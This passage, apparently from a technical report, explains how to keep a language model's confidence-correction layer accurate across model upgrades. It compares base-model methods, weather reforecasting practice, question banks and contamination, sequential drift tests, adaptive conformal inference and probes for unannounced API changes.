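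To find these cases, BUDDY uses a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to predict which dataset a case came from. In the standard form of this technique, a case's weight is proportional to the discriminator's odds that it came from the deployment. If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of cases from both datasets and gives a case an 80% chance of being from the deployment, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. At 20%, the weight is 0.25. The overlap matters because no weighting can help with a kind of question that the large dataset lacks.

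BUDDY consistently improved calibration over the methods it was compared with, on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, when few deployment cases were available. However, it was tested on a shift in the data rather than a change of model. Suppose the large dataset holds the old model's answers, and the new model gets the same questions and states the same confidence but is right more often. The discriminator would score the old cases as fully typical of the deployment and give them full weight, even though their grades are out of date. After an upgrade, BUDDY's weighting can account for a change in what users ask, but information about the change in the model itself still has to come from the small new sample.

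### Using the base model in place of grades

Ungraded questions are plentiful because deployed models receive them constantly. Luo et al. and Tan et al. both use them to correct a post-trained model's confidence, with the base model's confidence in place of grades. This relies on the finding that base models are often much better calibrated than the post-trained models built on them.

#### Temperature from the questions on which both models agree

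Luo and colleagues' method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), fits a single temperature. The operator gives the same multiple-choice questions to the base model and the post-trained model and keeps only those on which both choose the same option. DACA then chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. For example, if the base model gives 75% to one of two options and the post-trained model gives it 95%, a temperature of about 2.7 reduces the 95% to 75%.

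Leaving out the questions on which the two models disagree is essential. Suppose that the post-trained model chooses option C out of four and the base model gives C only 10%. No temperature can push the post-trained model's probability for C below 25%, so raising the temperature always improves the fit, however high it already is. Luo and colleagues prove this for any question on which the base model gives the chosen option less than an equal share of the probability. Including enough such questions would push the shared temperature far too high and make the post-trained model underconfident.

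With Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, DACA reduced the average ECE from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperatures fitted to graded questions did worse, at 0.097, probably because each subject had only a small graded set. DACA can also use the base version of a different model. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 3 12B to correct the confidence of GPT-4o, whose base model is not public, and reduced the ECE from 0.212 to 0.070.

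DACA assumes that the base model is well calibrated on the questions where it and the post-trained model agree, and that the temperature fitted on those questions also suits the ones where they disagree. After a big upgrade, the second assumption is more doubtful than the first. Post-training has changed the answers to the questions where the models disagree, and DACA uses no data on how often the new answers are right.

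#### Confidence from the base model's view of the answer

Tan and colleagues' method, BaseCal, avoids the disagreement problem by having the base model assess the post-trained model's own answer. One version, BaseCal-ReEval, is the procedure from the earlier trivia comparison. It uses the base model's average token probability for the finished answer, so the operator must run a second model on every answer.

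BaseCal-Proj does without that extra run. It learns a linear map from the post-trained model's final hidden state h to the base model's hidden state at the same token:

h′ = Wh + b

The base model's output layer then converts h′ into token probabilities. Training requires both models to process the same questions and answers, but nobody has to grade them. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, W has almost 17 million entries. The rule about fewer parameters doesn't rule this out, because it concerns parameters learned from scarce grades, and here every token of ungraded text supplies 4,096 target values.

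Tan and colleagues compared both versions with DACA and with a temperature fitted to graded answers. They did not use DACA on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with free-text answers. The figures are expected calibration error (ECE).

| Question set and model | Uncorrected | Graded temperature | DACA | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
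| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.257 | 0.226 | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.039 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.453 | 0.046 | – | 0.249 | 0.246 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.556 | 0.130 | – | 0.338 | 0.316 |

On MMLU, the methods without grades did about as well as the graded temperature or much better. On Natural Questions, they removed less than half of the error, while the graded temperature removed most of it. BaseCal can do no better than its reference, the base model's confidence, which is too high on those questions.

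Grades from a different set of questions were much less useful. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of questions and used it on another, the ECE was on average 0.089 higher than when they fitted it on the second set. BaseCal-Proj had no average increase in ECE in the same test, because it learns how the two models' hidden states correspond rather than how often the answers in one dataset are right.

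If an upgrade is only a new round of post-training on the same base model, BaseCal-ReEval can still use that base model as its reference and needs no refitting. BaseCal-Proj needs a new map, which can be fitted without graded cases. A new generation usually brings a new base model, and the operator then needs access to it and some evidence that it is well calibrated. Vendors of closed models seldom provide that access. Tan and colleagues did not test reasoning models, whose long answers contain many tokens that carry little information about whether the conclusion is right.

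Neither method can be used to detect its own failures, because both assume the base model's confidence is correct. If the base model learned a falsehood in pretraining and post-training didn't remove it, both models will give it high confidence. The operator therefore still needs some graded answers from the new model, but can use them to check the correction instead of fitting it. Thirty-five answers are too few to fit a new layer with many parameters, but they are enough to detect an error of 20 points.

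## Running the new model on past cases

A weather service can build up a record for a new model without waiting two years. It starts the model from the weather of a past date, has it forecast the following days, and compares the result with what the stations reported at the time. Meteorologists call this a *reforecast*. Thousands of reforecasts make a long record from a single model version, so the service no longer has to choose between a short record and one that mixes versions. The operator of a language model can similarly keep a bank of graded questions and put them to each new model.

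### How reforecasts work

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind and humidity across the model's grid. For a past date, this estimate comes from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations from that time with a model. The service runs the current model from the reanalysis for many dates over many years and pairs each forecast with the matching observation. It then fits the correction to these pairs and applies it to today's forecasts.

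The average of the reforecasts for one time of year also gives the model's own climate. *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re-forecasts proves beneficial* (Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues, 2019) describes how the European Centre uses this average to judge whether a coming week will be unusual. Suppose reforecasts for late July average 31 degrees at some place, 2 degrees above the true average. If today's forecast is 28 degrees, subtracting 31 gives an expected departure from normal of −3 degrees and removes the model's bias.

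The European and American services organise the work differently. The table compares their longer-range ensembles.

| | European Centre, sub-seasonal | US global ensemble, version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | The previous 20 | 1989–2019 |
| Start dates | Every odd day of the month | Every day |
| Ensemble members | 11 | 5, or 11 on Wednesdays |
| Forecast length | 46 days | 16 days, or 35 on Wednesdays |
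| Members in the real-time forecast | 101 | 31 |
| Production | Continuous, alongside the real-time forecasts | One fixed set for the model version |

The European schedule dates from November 2024. Before that, the Centre ran reforecasts every Monday and Thursday. In *IFS upgrade improves near-surface wind and temperature forecasts*, Roberts says that running them more often helps calibration, and that fixed calendar dates make it possible to compare reforecasts produced in different years. Medium-range reforecasts also cover 20 years with 11 members, but start only every fourth day. ECMWF's *Detailed model description* lists the same sub-seasonal set-up for the model version introduced in May 2026.

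In a 31-day month, the Centre's sub-seasonal system makes more runs for past dates (16 × 20 × 11 = 3,520) than for the coming weeks (31 × 101 = 3,131).

The American set contains about 66,000 runs. Guan, Zhu and colleagues explain in *GEFSv12 Reforecast Dataset for Supporting Subseasonal and Hydrometeorological Applications* that the service saved computation by using fewer members than in its real-time forecasts. This was the first time NOAA had officially made a reanalysis and reforecasts part of an upgrade to this ensemble.

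The reforecasts for version 13 have gone less smoothly. Fu and Barton (2025) report in *GEFSv13 updates* that some runs crashed because the starting conditions at the surface did not match the model's grid, and that the code contained bugs. The upgrade plan had also changed, so the version due to enter service was newer than the one used for the reforecasts. The team decided to redo the reforecasts with the newer version, because using the same model for reforecasts and live forecasts is crucial for calibration.

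### What a long record adds

In 2008, Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker, in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, measured the gain for 12-hour rainfall across the contiguous United States. They used a 2005 version of the European ensemble and a 1998 version of the American one. For each rainfall threshold, they fitted a logistic equation with the ensemble's mean and spread as predictors, once on the latest 30 days of forecasts and once on 20 autumns of weekly reforecasts. They tested both fits on forecasts from autumn 2005.

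For light rain, the 30 days of forecasts did nearly as well as the 20 years of reforecasts. For heavy rain, the reforecasts were much better. If heavy rain falls in 2% of 12-hour periods, 30 forecasts for one place contain fewer than one heavy fall on average. The reforecasts gave each place 266 cases, which would include about five heavy falls. Hamill and his co-authors added data from ten other places with a similar rainfall climate, making 2,926 cases with about 59 heavy falls. Only this last sample is large enough for two predictors under the rule of ten events per predictor.

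The correction mattered more than the choice of model. After correction with reforecasts, the old American model was much more skilful than the uncorrected European one. Using daily instead of weekly reforecasts improved the American forecasts only slightly, presumably because consecutive days often have similar weather. A forecasting service can therefore avoid most of the computing by running reforecasts weekly instead of daily.

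For short-range temperature, a companion study found that a few recent weeks of forecasts worked about as well as 20 years of them. The long record helped at longer ranges, where random errors are larger and make the bias harder to estimate. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, 30 independent cases estimate the bias to within about 0.4 degrees. If it is 5 degrees, 30 cases leave an uncertainty of 0.9 degrees, and reducing that to 0.4 takes about 190 cases.

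### The cost, and starting conditions that change

Reforecasts take computer time that could go to other uses, such as a finer grid. Hamill and colleagues argue that only very large gains in skill justify that time, and that short-range temperature forecasts arguably did not gain enough. In *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)*, Lerch, Schulz and colleagues (2025) call a large reforecast archive the ideal solution to model changes, but usually infeasible.

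A set of past forecasts can be inconsistent even when the same model made them all. Hamill, in *Changes in the Systematic Errors of Global Reforecasts*, examined an earlier American set in which one model version made all the forecasts from 1985 onward. The service kept a known fault in the model's land-surface tables so that every forecast would share it. But the starting conditions came from a reanalysis until early 2011 and then from the service's daily analyses, and the system that produced those analyses was upgraded several times.

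Over the Great Plains, the starting conditions became much moister. In the warm season, the dew point rose by 1 to 3°C relative to a stable European reanalysis. In spring, the 80th percentile of the energy available for thunderstorms rose from 800 to about 2,100 joules per kilogram. One-day forecasts showed much of this change, but five-day forecasts showed hardly any, because by then the model had drifted to its own climate. A thunderstorm correction that used this energy as a short-range predictor would have been fitted to two quite different records. Rainfall was less sensitive, and the fitted equations for it showed no obvious break in 2011.

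The European Centre had a similar problem with soil and snow. Its reforecasts started from a land simulation that was inconsistent with the real-time analysis, which made ordinary summer forecasts for the Great Plains look falsely cold. In June 2019 the Centre switched to a newer reanalysis for both air and land. This removed the false cold signal and, in tests, improved the reforecasts up to at least the third week.

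Hamill recommends waiting until a major upgrade has proved stable before producing reforecasts. He also suggests that services consider the effect on the correction when deciding whether to upgrade. A change that slightly reduces the raw error but greatly alters the bias can make the corrected forecasts worse, unless the service has the resources to produce a new set of reforecasts.

### The German archive and its version indicators

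The German weather service instead accepted a record that mixes several model versions, because its warnings concern events so rare that a short record from one version would contain very few of them. Hess describes an archive of about eight years of operational forecasts. The largest model change in that period came in May 2018, when the service refined the grid from 2.8 to 2.2 kilometres and updated the terrain.

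For technical reasons, only one year of reforecasts with the new model was possible. The service added that year to the archive, but the improvement over training on the old model's forecasts alone was insignificant. Hess concludes that for rare events a longer series matters more than an unaltered model. The experiment supports this only for a choice between many years of mixed model versions and one extra year from a single version, since nobody could test twenty years from a single version. The rarity of the events is still a strong argument for a longer series, because six years of data pooled from every station and forecast run contained only slightly more than 130 cases of gusts above 38.6 metres per second, or about 22 a year.

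To limit the damage from mixing versions, the German system offers the regression an *indicator*, an extra predictor v that is 1 before a model change and 0 after it. With one ordinary predictor x, the equation is

ŷ = c₀ + c₁x + c₂v

The constant is c₀ + c₂ for the old model and c₀ for the new one. Suppose the old model's gust forecasts were 2 metres per second too high and the new model's are unbiased. The fit then gives c₀ = 0, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −2. Forecasts from both versions help estimate the slope c₁, and the old bias does not affect new forecasts.

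The indicator can correct for a constant shift between the models, but not for a change of slope. Suppose the right correction was 2 + 0.8x for the old model and is x for the new one. If the forecasts average 10 metres per second under both versions, with the same spread and equally many cases, the regression fits 1 + 0.9x to both. The coefficient c₂ is zero because the two corrections agree at the average, and the selection procedure would probably drop the indicator. But when the new model forecasts a gust of 25, the equation lowers it to 23.5, and the error is largest in the storms that the warnings are for.

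An *interaction term*, the product of the indicator and the predictor, lets the slope differ as well:

ŷ = c₀ + c₁x + c₂v + c₃vx

Here the fit would give c₀ = 0, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 and c₃ = −0.2, which is right for both versions, but the service has to estimate another coefficient. If it added such a term for every predictor, it would in effect fit two separate equations, and the old archive would no longer help to fit the new equation.

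Both forms need some cases from the new model. Without them, v equals 1 throughout the record, and the regression cannot separate c₂ from c₀. Frequent upgrades make this harder, because an indicator for every update would leave some updates with only a few weeks of data. The archive that Lerch and colleagues published runs to June 2023 and covers three named model systems, and the service made four more updates in the first part of 2024.

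### A bank of graded questions

For a language model, the past cases are questions with known answers. The operator stores each question with its subject, its date and a reference answer or marking guide. When a new model arrives, the operator runs it on every stored question and grades its answers, as in a test before the switch, then fits the correction layer to the results.

Running a new language model on past questions is easier than reforecasting the weather in one respect, because the stored questions are exact copies of the originals. A weather service has to reconstruct the atmosphere of, say, 1995. Grading is harder, because the new model's answers may need new grades.

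Suppose the bank has 5,000 questions, and the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each prompt has 500 tokens and each answer has 1,500, including the model's reasoning. A program can mark 3,000 of the answers against a key. A person has to read the other 2,000, at three minutes each and $40 an hour.

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the answers | 2.5 million × $3 + 7.5 million × $15 (per million) | $120 |
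| Mark 3,000 by key | Run a program | Almost nothing |
| Mark 2,000 by hand | 100 hours × $40 | $4,000 |

If the layer uses agreement among ten samples, generation costs $1,200. If an expert paid $100 an hour takes ten minutes to grade each answer, grading costs about $33,000. A second language model could grade the answers for about $18, assuming 2,000 input and 200 output tokens per answer at the same prices. The operator would then pay people another $400 to check 200 of its grades, because a grader's mistakes do not average out. Nearly all the money for a question bank goes on grading, whereas in weather forecasting the observations already exist and the computing is expensive.

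The operator can reuse a mark when the new model's answer means the same as one already graded. If that holds for 1,400 of the 2,000 hand-marked questions, only 600 answers need reading, and the cost falls to $1,200. This works for short factual answers, but long ones rarely match closely enough.

As with heavy rain, the bank helps most with rare cases, which here are confident mistakes. Suppose the new model gives at least 95% confidence on 2,000 of the questions and gets 4% of those wrong. The bank supplies 80 confident mistakes, while 50 freshly graded answers would contain about one. For a small but critical subject, even 5,000 questions may be too few. The operator can then use the German method and pool answers from several model versions, with an indicator for each version in the logistic equation.

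### Questions that enter the training data

A question bank is no longer useful if the new model has trained on it, a problem known as *contamination*. The model may answer from memory, so its success rate on the bank is no longer a reliable estimate of its success rate on users' questions.

The harm is probably greatest at high confidence, because a model usually gives high confidence to answers it has memorized. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 questions have leaked, and the model answers all of them correctly with 95% confidence. It also gives 95% confidence to 1,200 other answers, of which 80% are right.

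| Answers with a stated 95% | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | 500 | 100% |
| Other questions | 1,200 | 80% |
| Whole bank | 1,700 | 86% |

Because a tenth of the bank leaked, the refitted layer converts 95% to 86%, when the right figure for new questions is 80%. This makes the layer 6 points overconfident where users trust it most. Holding back part of the bank for testing would not reveal the error, because leaked questions would appear in both parts. The leaked questions would also raise the AUROC, because the model answers them confidently and correctly. In Michael and colleagues' test, memory of the public life tables may have helped some reasoning models in a similar way.

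An operator can look for leakage by adding newly written questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. Suppose the old model gets 74% of the existing bank right and 72% of 500 fresh questions, and the new model gets 90% and 80%. The new model gains 16 points on the existing bank but only 8 on the fresh questions. The 8-point difference between these gains has a standard error of less than 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The operator should repeat the comparison for the gap between confidence and accuracy, since the layer has to correct that gap.

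### New kinds of question and changed tools

A question bank also becomes outdated when users start asking different kinds of questions. If programming makes up 5% of the bank but 25% of current use, the operator can give each programming question five times its normal weight. This corrects the overall average, but the estimate for programming still comes from the same 250 questions.

Tasks for AI agents go out of date faster, because the result depends on more than the stored text. A task from last year may ask an agent to repair a program that uses a software library, search the web, or fill in a form on a site. If the library has a new version or the site has a new layout, the agent may fail because of that change and not because of the model. An agent may also succeed only because a web search now returns a page that contains the solution.

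The operator can freeze the environment by storing the old library and replaying recorded tool responses. This keeps the tasks comparable between models, but the recordings cover only the requests that earlier agents made, and a new agent may make different ones. A frozen environment also becomes less like the one users have over time. The American reforecasts had the same conflict between consistency with the past and consistency with the present. For agents, it is safer to use frozen tasks for comparing models and to fit the correction layer on tasks run with current tools.

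### Renewing the bank and keeping part of it secret

The European Centre's 20-year window moves forward every year, and a question bank can be updated in the same way. Before each upgrade, the operator writes or collects 1,000 new questions that reflect recent use and puts them to both the old and the new model. The operator first uses these questions as the test set, then, after the switch, adds them to the questions used for fitting and drops the oldest 1,000. With two upgrades a year, a bank of 5,000 questions is fully replaced in two and a half years, but most of the questions stay the same from one model to the next.

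Events such as a leak, a large shift in what users ask, or a change in the facts that makes reference answers wrong call for earlier renewal. The timing should also take account of what happened with the American version 13. If the operator runs the bank on a preview release and the vendor then changes the model, the results may apply to a model that never enters service.

The test questions and their reference answers have to stay secret until the test is over. Nobody should use them to write prompts, fit the layer or train a model. Secrecy is limited with a hosted model, because the vendor receives every question the operator sends. A contract can forbid the vendor to train on them, but it is safer to use questions written after the model's training ended. These cannot have been in its training data, unless they are reworded copies of older ones. Once a vendor has seen a question, the operator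 can't be sure it will be new to the next model.

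## Detecting a correction that no longer fits

A test before the switch covers one version of the model and one set of questions. Afterwards, users ask new questions and the model can change again without notice, so the operator has to keep checking the correction layer for as long as it is in use. These checks require either newly graded answers or indirect signs of a change.

### Scoring the layer against the raw signal

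The basic check is a rolling Brier score. The operator grades a random sample of answers each day and scores the last 500 twice, once with the corrected confidence and once with the raw confidence. If c is the corrected confidence, r the raw confidence and y the mark, the two scores for one answer differ by

(c − y)² − (r − y)² = (c − r)(c + r − 2y)

A positive average means that the layer is doing harm. Suppose that the layer still converts 90% to 70% and 60% to 40%, and that the last 500 graded answers all come from a new model:

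| Raw confidence | Layer's output | Answers | Right | Brier score, raw | Brier score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 300 | 88% | 0.106 | 0.138 |
| 60% | 40% | 200 | 45% | 0.270 | 0.250 |
| All | – | 500 | 71% | 0.172 | 0.183 |

Overall, users would be better off without the layer, so the operator should switch it off until a refit is ready. The operator could instead switch it off only in the top confidence band, the only band that does worse with the layer. Keeping it for the lower band would give a Brier score of 0.164. The harm in the top band is too large to be chance, since the average difference is 0.032 with a standard error of less than 0.008.

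A rolling score reacts late. When only 100 of the 500 answers come from the changed model, a 10-point fall in its success rate looks like a fall of 2 points. A shorter window reacts sooner but is noisier.

### How many graded answers a small error takes

Suppose that the layer outputs 80% and the operator wants to notice if such answers are really right only 75% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the error, the number of graded answers needed in that band is

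n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.75, n is about 530. Halving the error roughly quadruples n, so an error of 10 points needs only about 140 answers. If the operator grades 50 answers a day and a fifth of them fall in this band, collecting 530 takes nearly eight weeks.

### Checking every day without false alarms

This calculation assumes a single test at the end. An operator with a daily chart will be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks significant, and each look adds a chance of a false alarm. If the operator tests all the answers so far at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With 100 batches it is about 37%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is certain.

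Sequential tests keep the total chance of a false alarm within a fixed limit, α, however often the operator looks. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain them as a betting game in *Sequential model confidence sets*. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis under test, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the alarm goes off when the money reaches 20 units.

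To test the 80% band, the gambler can bet that the true rate is 75%. Each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375, and each wrong one by 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. If the layer is correct, the expected factor is 0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1. The stake reaches 20 after about 410 answers on average if the true rate is 75%, and after about 140 if it is 70%. The gambler can also put half of the starting stake on the opposite bet, that the rate has risen, which adds roughly 100 answers to the 410.

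This test suits a change with a known date better than an unannounced one. While the layer is correct, the stake tends to shrink, typically to about 0.001 after 1,000 answers. If the model then changes, the gambler first has to win back what was lost. A CUSUM chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, avoids this problem by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It will eventually give a false alarm, so the operator sets the alarm level based on how often false alarms are tolerable.

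### Eight wind-gust corrections and three upgrades

Arnold and colleagues use sequential tests to compare several forecasters at once. Their *sequential model confidence set* starts with all the candidates and drops any that become significantly worse than another. With 90% confidence, the set contains the best forecasters at every moment of the study. In a simulation with 49 forecasters, an older method designed for a single test at the end kept the best one only about 80% of the time, although its nominal level was also 90%. The sequential method never dropped the best forecaster in 1,000 runs, but because it is so cautious, it still had about eight candidates left on average after 1,000 rounds.

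The researchers then applied the method to German wind gusts. The record runs from December 2010 to June 2023 and covers 174 stations, 166 of which had enough data. They fitted eight corrections on forecasts up to the end of 2015 and left them unchanged from 2016 on. Major upgrades of the weather model followed in March 2017, May 2018 and February 2021. They compared the eight corrections and the raw ensemble using the CRPS of 18-hour forecasts.

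Schulz and Lerch (2021) had developed and compared the same eight corrections in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, using data from before the upgrades. Three of the corrections use only the ensemble's gust forecasts, and the other five also use variables such as temperature and pressure.

| Forecast | Fitted to | Result at individual stations |
|---|---|---|
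| Raw ensemble | – | Dropped at most stations within a year |
| Three methods using gust forecasts only | Each station | Dropped fairly quickly |
| Gradient boosting and quantile regression forest | Each station | Dropped gradually until early 2021 |
| Histogram estimation network | All stations together | Returned at some stations after the 2021 upgrade |
| Distributional regression network and Bernstein quantile network | All stations together | Kept at almost all stations, though the first dropped out at some in the last year |

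When Arnold and colleagues averaged the scores over all stations, the last two networks stayed in the set for the whole period. The raw ensemble dropped out first, and no method re-entered. The two best corrections before the upgrades were therefore still the best of the group more than seven years after their training data ended, even though the available predictors included each station's average forecast bias for 2010–2015, which describes the old weather model.

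The ranking was less stable at individual stations. At 55 of them, methods that had dropped out came back towards the end, and at another 55 at least one method repeatedly dropped out and returned. At the Kiel lighthouse, three corrections became competitive again after long absences. The corrections had become outdated at different rates, so a ranking from before an upgrade may not hold for every station afterwards.

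The study does not measure how much accuracy the corrections lost with age, because it includes no refitted version for comparison. The set also depends on the average score since 2016, so an early lead can hide a recent failure. A method that led until the 2021 upgrade and then trailed by the same margin would still have the better average in June 2023, because it would have led for five years and trailed for less than two and a half.

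A language model's operator can compare the raw confidence, the old correction layer, a refitted layer and a general judge in the same way. This takes no extra grading, because grading each answer once is enough to score all four. Restarting the comparison after each known upgrade would keep good results from before the upgrade from hiding failures after it.

### Corrections that adjust themselves

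Another option is to adjust the correction slightly after every graded answer, rather than only after an alarm. The best-studied version comes from *conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%.

For a multiple-choice question, each option gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. The operator takes 99 graded questions, finds the score of the right option on each, and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold for including options in a prediction set. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set contains the first two. The chance that a new question's right answer falls inside its set is 90/100, provided the old and new questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries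 no information, but a model change breaks that condition.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the error rate used to set the threshold move with the results:

α next = α now + γ(target − error)

The error is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size, which they set at 0.005. With a target of 0.10 and a starting value of 0.10, three outcomes give:

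| Outcome | Change in α | New α |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the set | 0.005 × (0.10 − 0) = +0.0005 | 0.1005 |
| Right answer missed | 0.005 × (0.10 − 1) = −0.0045 | 0.0960 |
| Right answer in the set | +0.0005 | 0.0965 |

A lower α makes the next set larger. Nine successes raise α by exactly as much as one miss lowers it, so α settles where the sets miss one answer in ten. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the same update for safety analysis.

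The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. Once α falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so α can never drift far. After T outcomes, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. Here that is 181/T, or 18 points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 points after 10,000.

The guarantee covers only the average over all questions. If law makes up a fifth of the questions, and the sets miss 30% of the right answers in law and 5% elsewhere, they miss 10% overall. The guarantee would also hold if the sets included every option for nine questions out of ten and no options for the tenth.

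It also implies little about the period just after a change. Suppose an upgrade raises the miss rate to 30%, and α has to fall from 0.10 to 0.02 to bring it back to 10%. If the excess miss rate shrinks in proportion to α's remaining distance from 0.02, as in an example from Gibbs and Candès, half of the excess remains after 55 graded outcomes, and users see about 16 extra misses in total. A step size of 0.05 would cut the extra misses to about two. But a single miss would then push α from 0.02 to below 0, and the next set would include every option.

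Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility. It stayed close to its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed threshold failed for Fannie Mae. They averaged the results over 500 trading days, which would hide a bad month. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method meant to recover faster.

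A layer that outputs a probability q can adjust the constant in its Platt equation in the same way, by adding γ(y − q) after each graded answer. With a step size γ of 0.05, a layer that outputs 70% when the model is right 88% of the time closes half of the gap in about 75 answers. The operator should record these adjustments, because a constant that keeps moving in one direction is a sign that the model has changed.

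### Signs that need no grades

Some changes can be detected before anyone grades an answer. If 30% of last week's 1,000 answers had a raw confidence of at least 95%, and 45% of this week's 1,000 do, the difference is about seven standard errors. Agreement between sampled answers to the same question can shift as sharply. Liu found that unanimous answers became more common after Qwen3-14B's post-training, and that increase would be clear in a sample of 100 questions.

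Either shift can also happen because users have started asking easier questions. Testing the model on a fixed set of probe questions rules this out, because then only the model or its settings can have changed.

None of these signs measures whether the answers are right. In the earlier 90% example, the new model could state 90% confidence as often as the old one did, so the distribution of confidence would not show the layer's 18-point error. A shift in these signs is a reason to grade more answers, but the lack of one doesn't justify stopping.

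### Changes that providers did not announce

In an early study of changing models, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version, while GPT-3.5 improved. GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because it had become less likely to follow prompts to reason step by step. If its raw confidence had not changed, a correction layer whose average output matched its accuracy in March would have been 33 percentage points too high in June. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT more closely, repeating questions from 21 benchmarks daily or monthly.

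Later work looks for changes to a model whose name stays the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that secretly serve a different model from the one they advertise, and *You've Changed* (2025) uses ordinary generated text to detect unannounced updates.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, propose a much cheaper test. They send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the test compares each token's average over two adjacent periods of 24 hourly requests. In trials on open-weight models, the test could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a small benchmark.

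They monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and one of the 37 was probably only a change in how the provider displayed tokens. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

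Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that last restriction. They look for prompts on which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. If the odds start at 1:1 and one token's logit rises by 0.01, they move to about 1.01:1 at a temperature of 1, but to about 22,000:1 at a temperature of 0.001. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

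Such probes react to changes far too small to harm a correction layer, so an alarm should lead to a graded test and not directly to a refit. They can also miss changes outside the model. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported complaints that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool, which it explained to users in the product.
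- From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
- On 16 April, a new instruction to write briefly reduced coding quality. A broader evaluation later measured a 3% drop.

The API that outside developers use was unaffected, so a probe sent through it would not have detected the problems. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce them at first either. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline.

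A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from an overall score. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded some of Claude's answers, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that the incident was closed on 17 September. According to the 2026 paper on tied tokens, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. If a fault affecting 16% of requests lowered their success rate from 80% to 60%, the overall rate would fall by 3.2 points, and detecting that drop would take about 1,300 graded answers. Within the affected group, about 36 would be enough, provided the operator had recorded the product, settings and server behind each answer and could identify the group from those records.

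### Errors among answers that nobody reviews

Many operators have people review only doubtful answers. Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers a month, sends the 8,000 with a corrected confidence of at least 80% straight to users, and has people review the other 2,000. A model change then lowers the success rate of the confident answers from 95% to 85%. Wrong answers in that group rise from 400 to 1,200 a month, but the reviewers see none of them, and the rolling Brier score of the reviewed answers stays the same. A self-adjusting correction would not react, and a refit on the reviewed answers would have no data from the confidence range where the failure occurred.

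The remedy is to review a random share of the confident answers as well. A 2% audit gives 160 a month, enough to estimate their success rate to within about 6 points. Each audited answer has to count 50 times, because it stands for 50 that nobody checked. If 1,200 of the 2,000 doubtful answers and 136 of the 160 audited ones are right, the overall success rate is

(1,200 + 136 × 50) / 10,000 = 80%

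Pooling the 2,160 marks without weights would give 62%.

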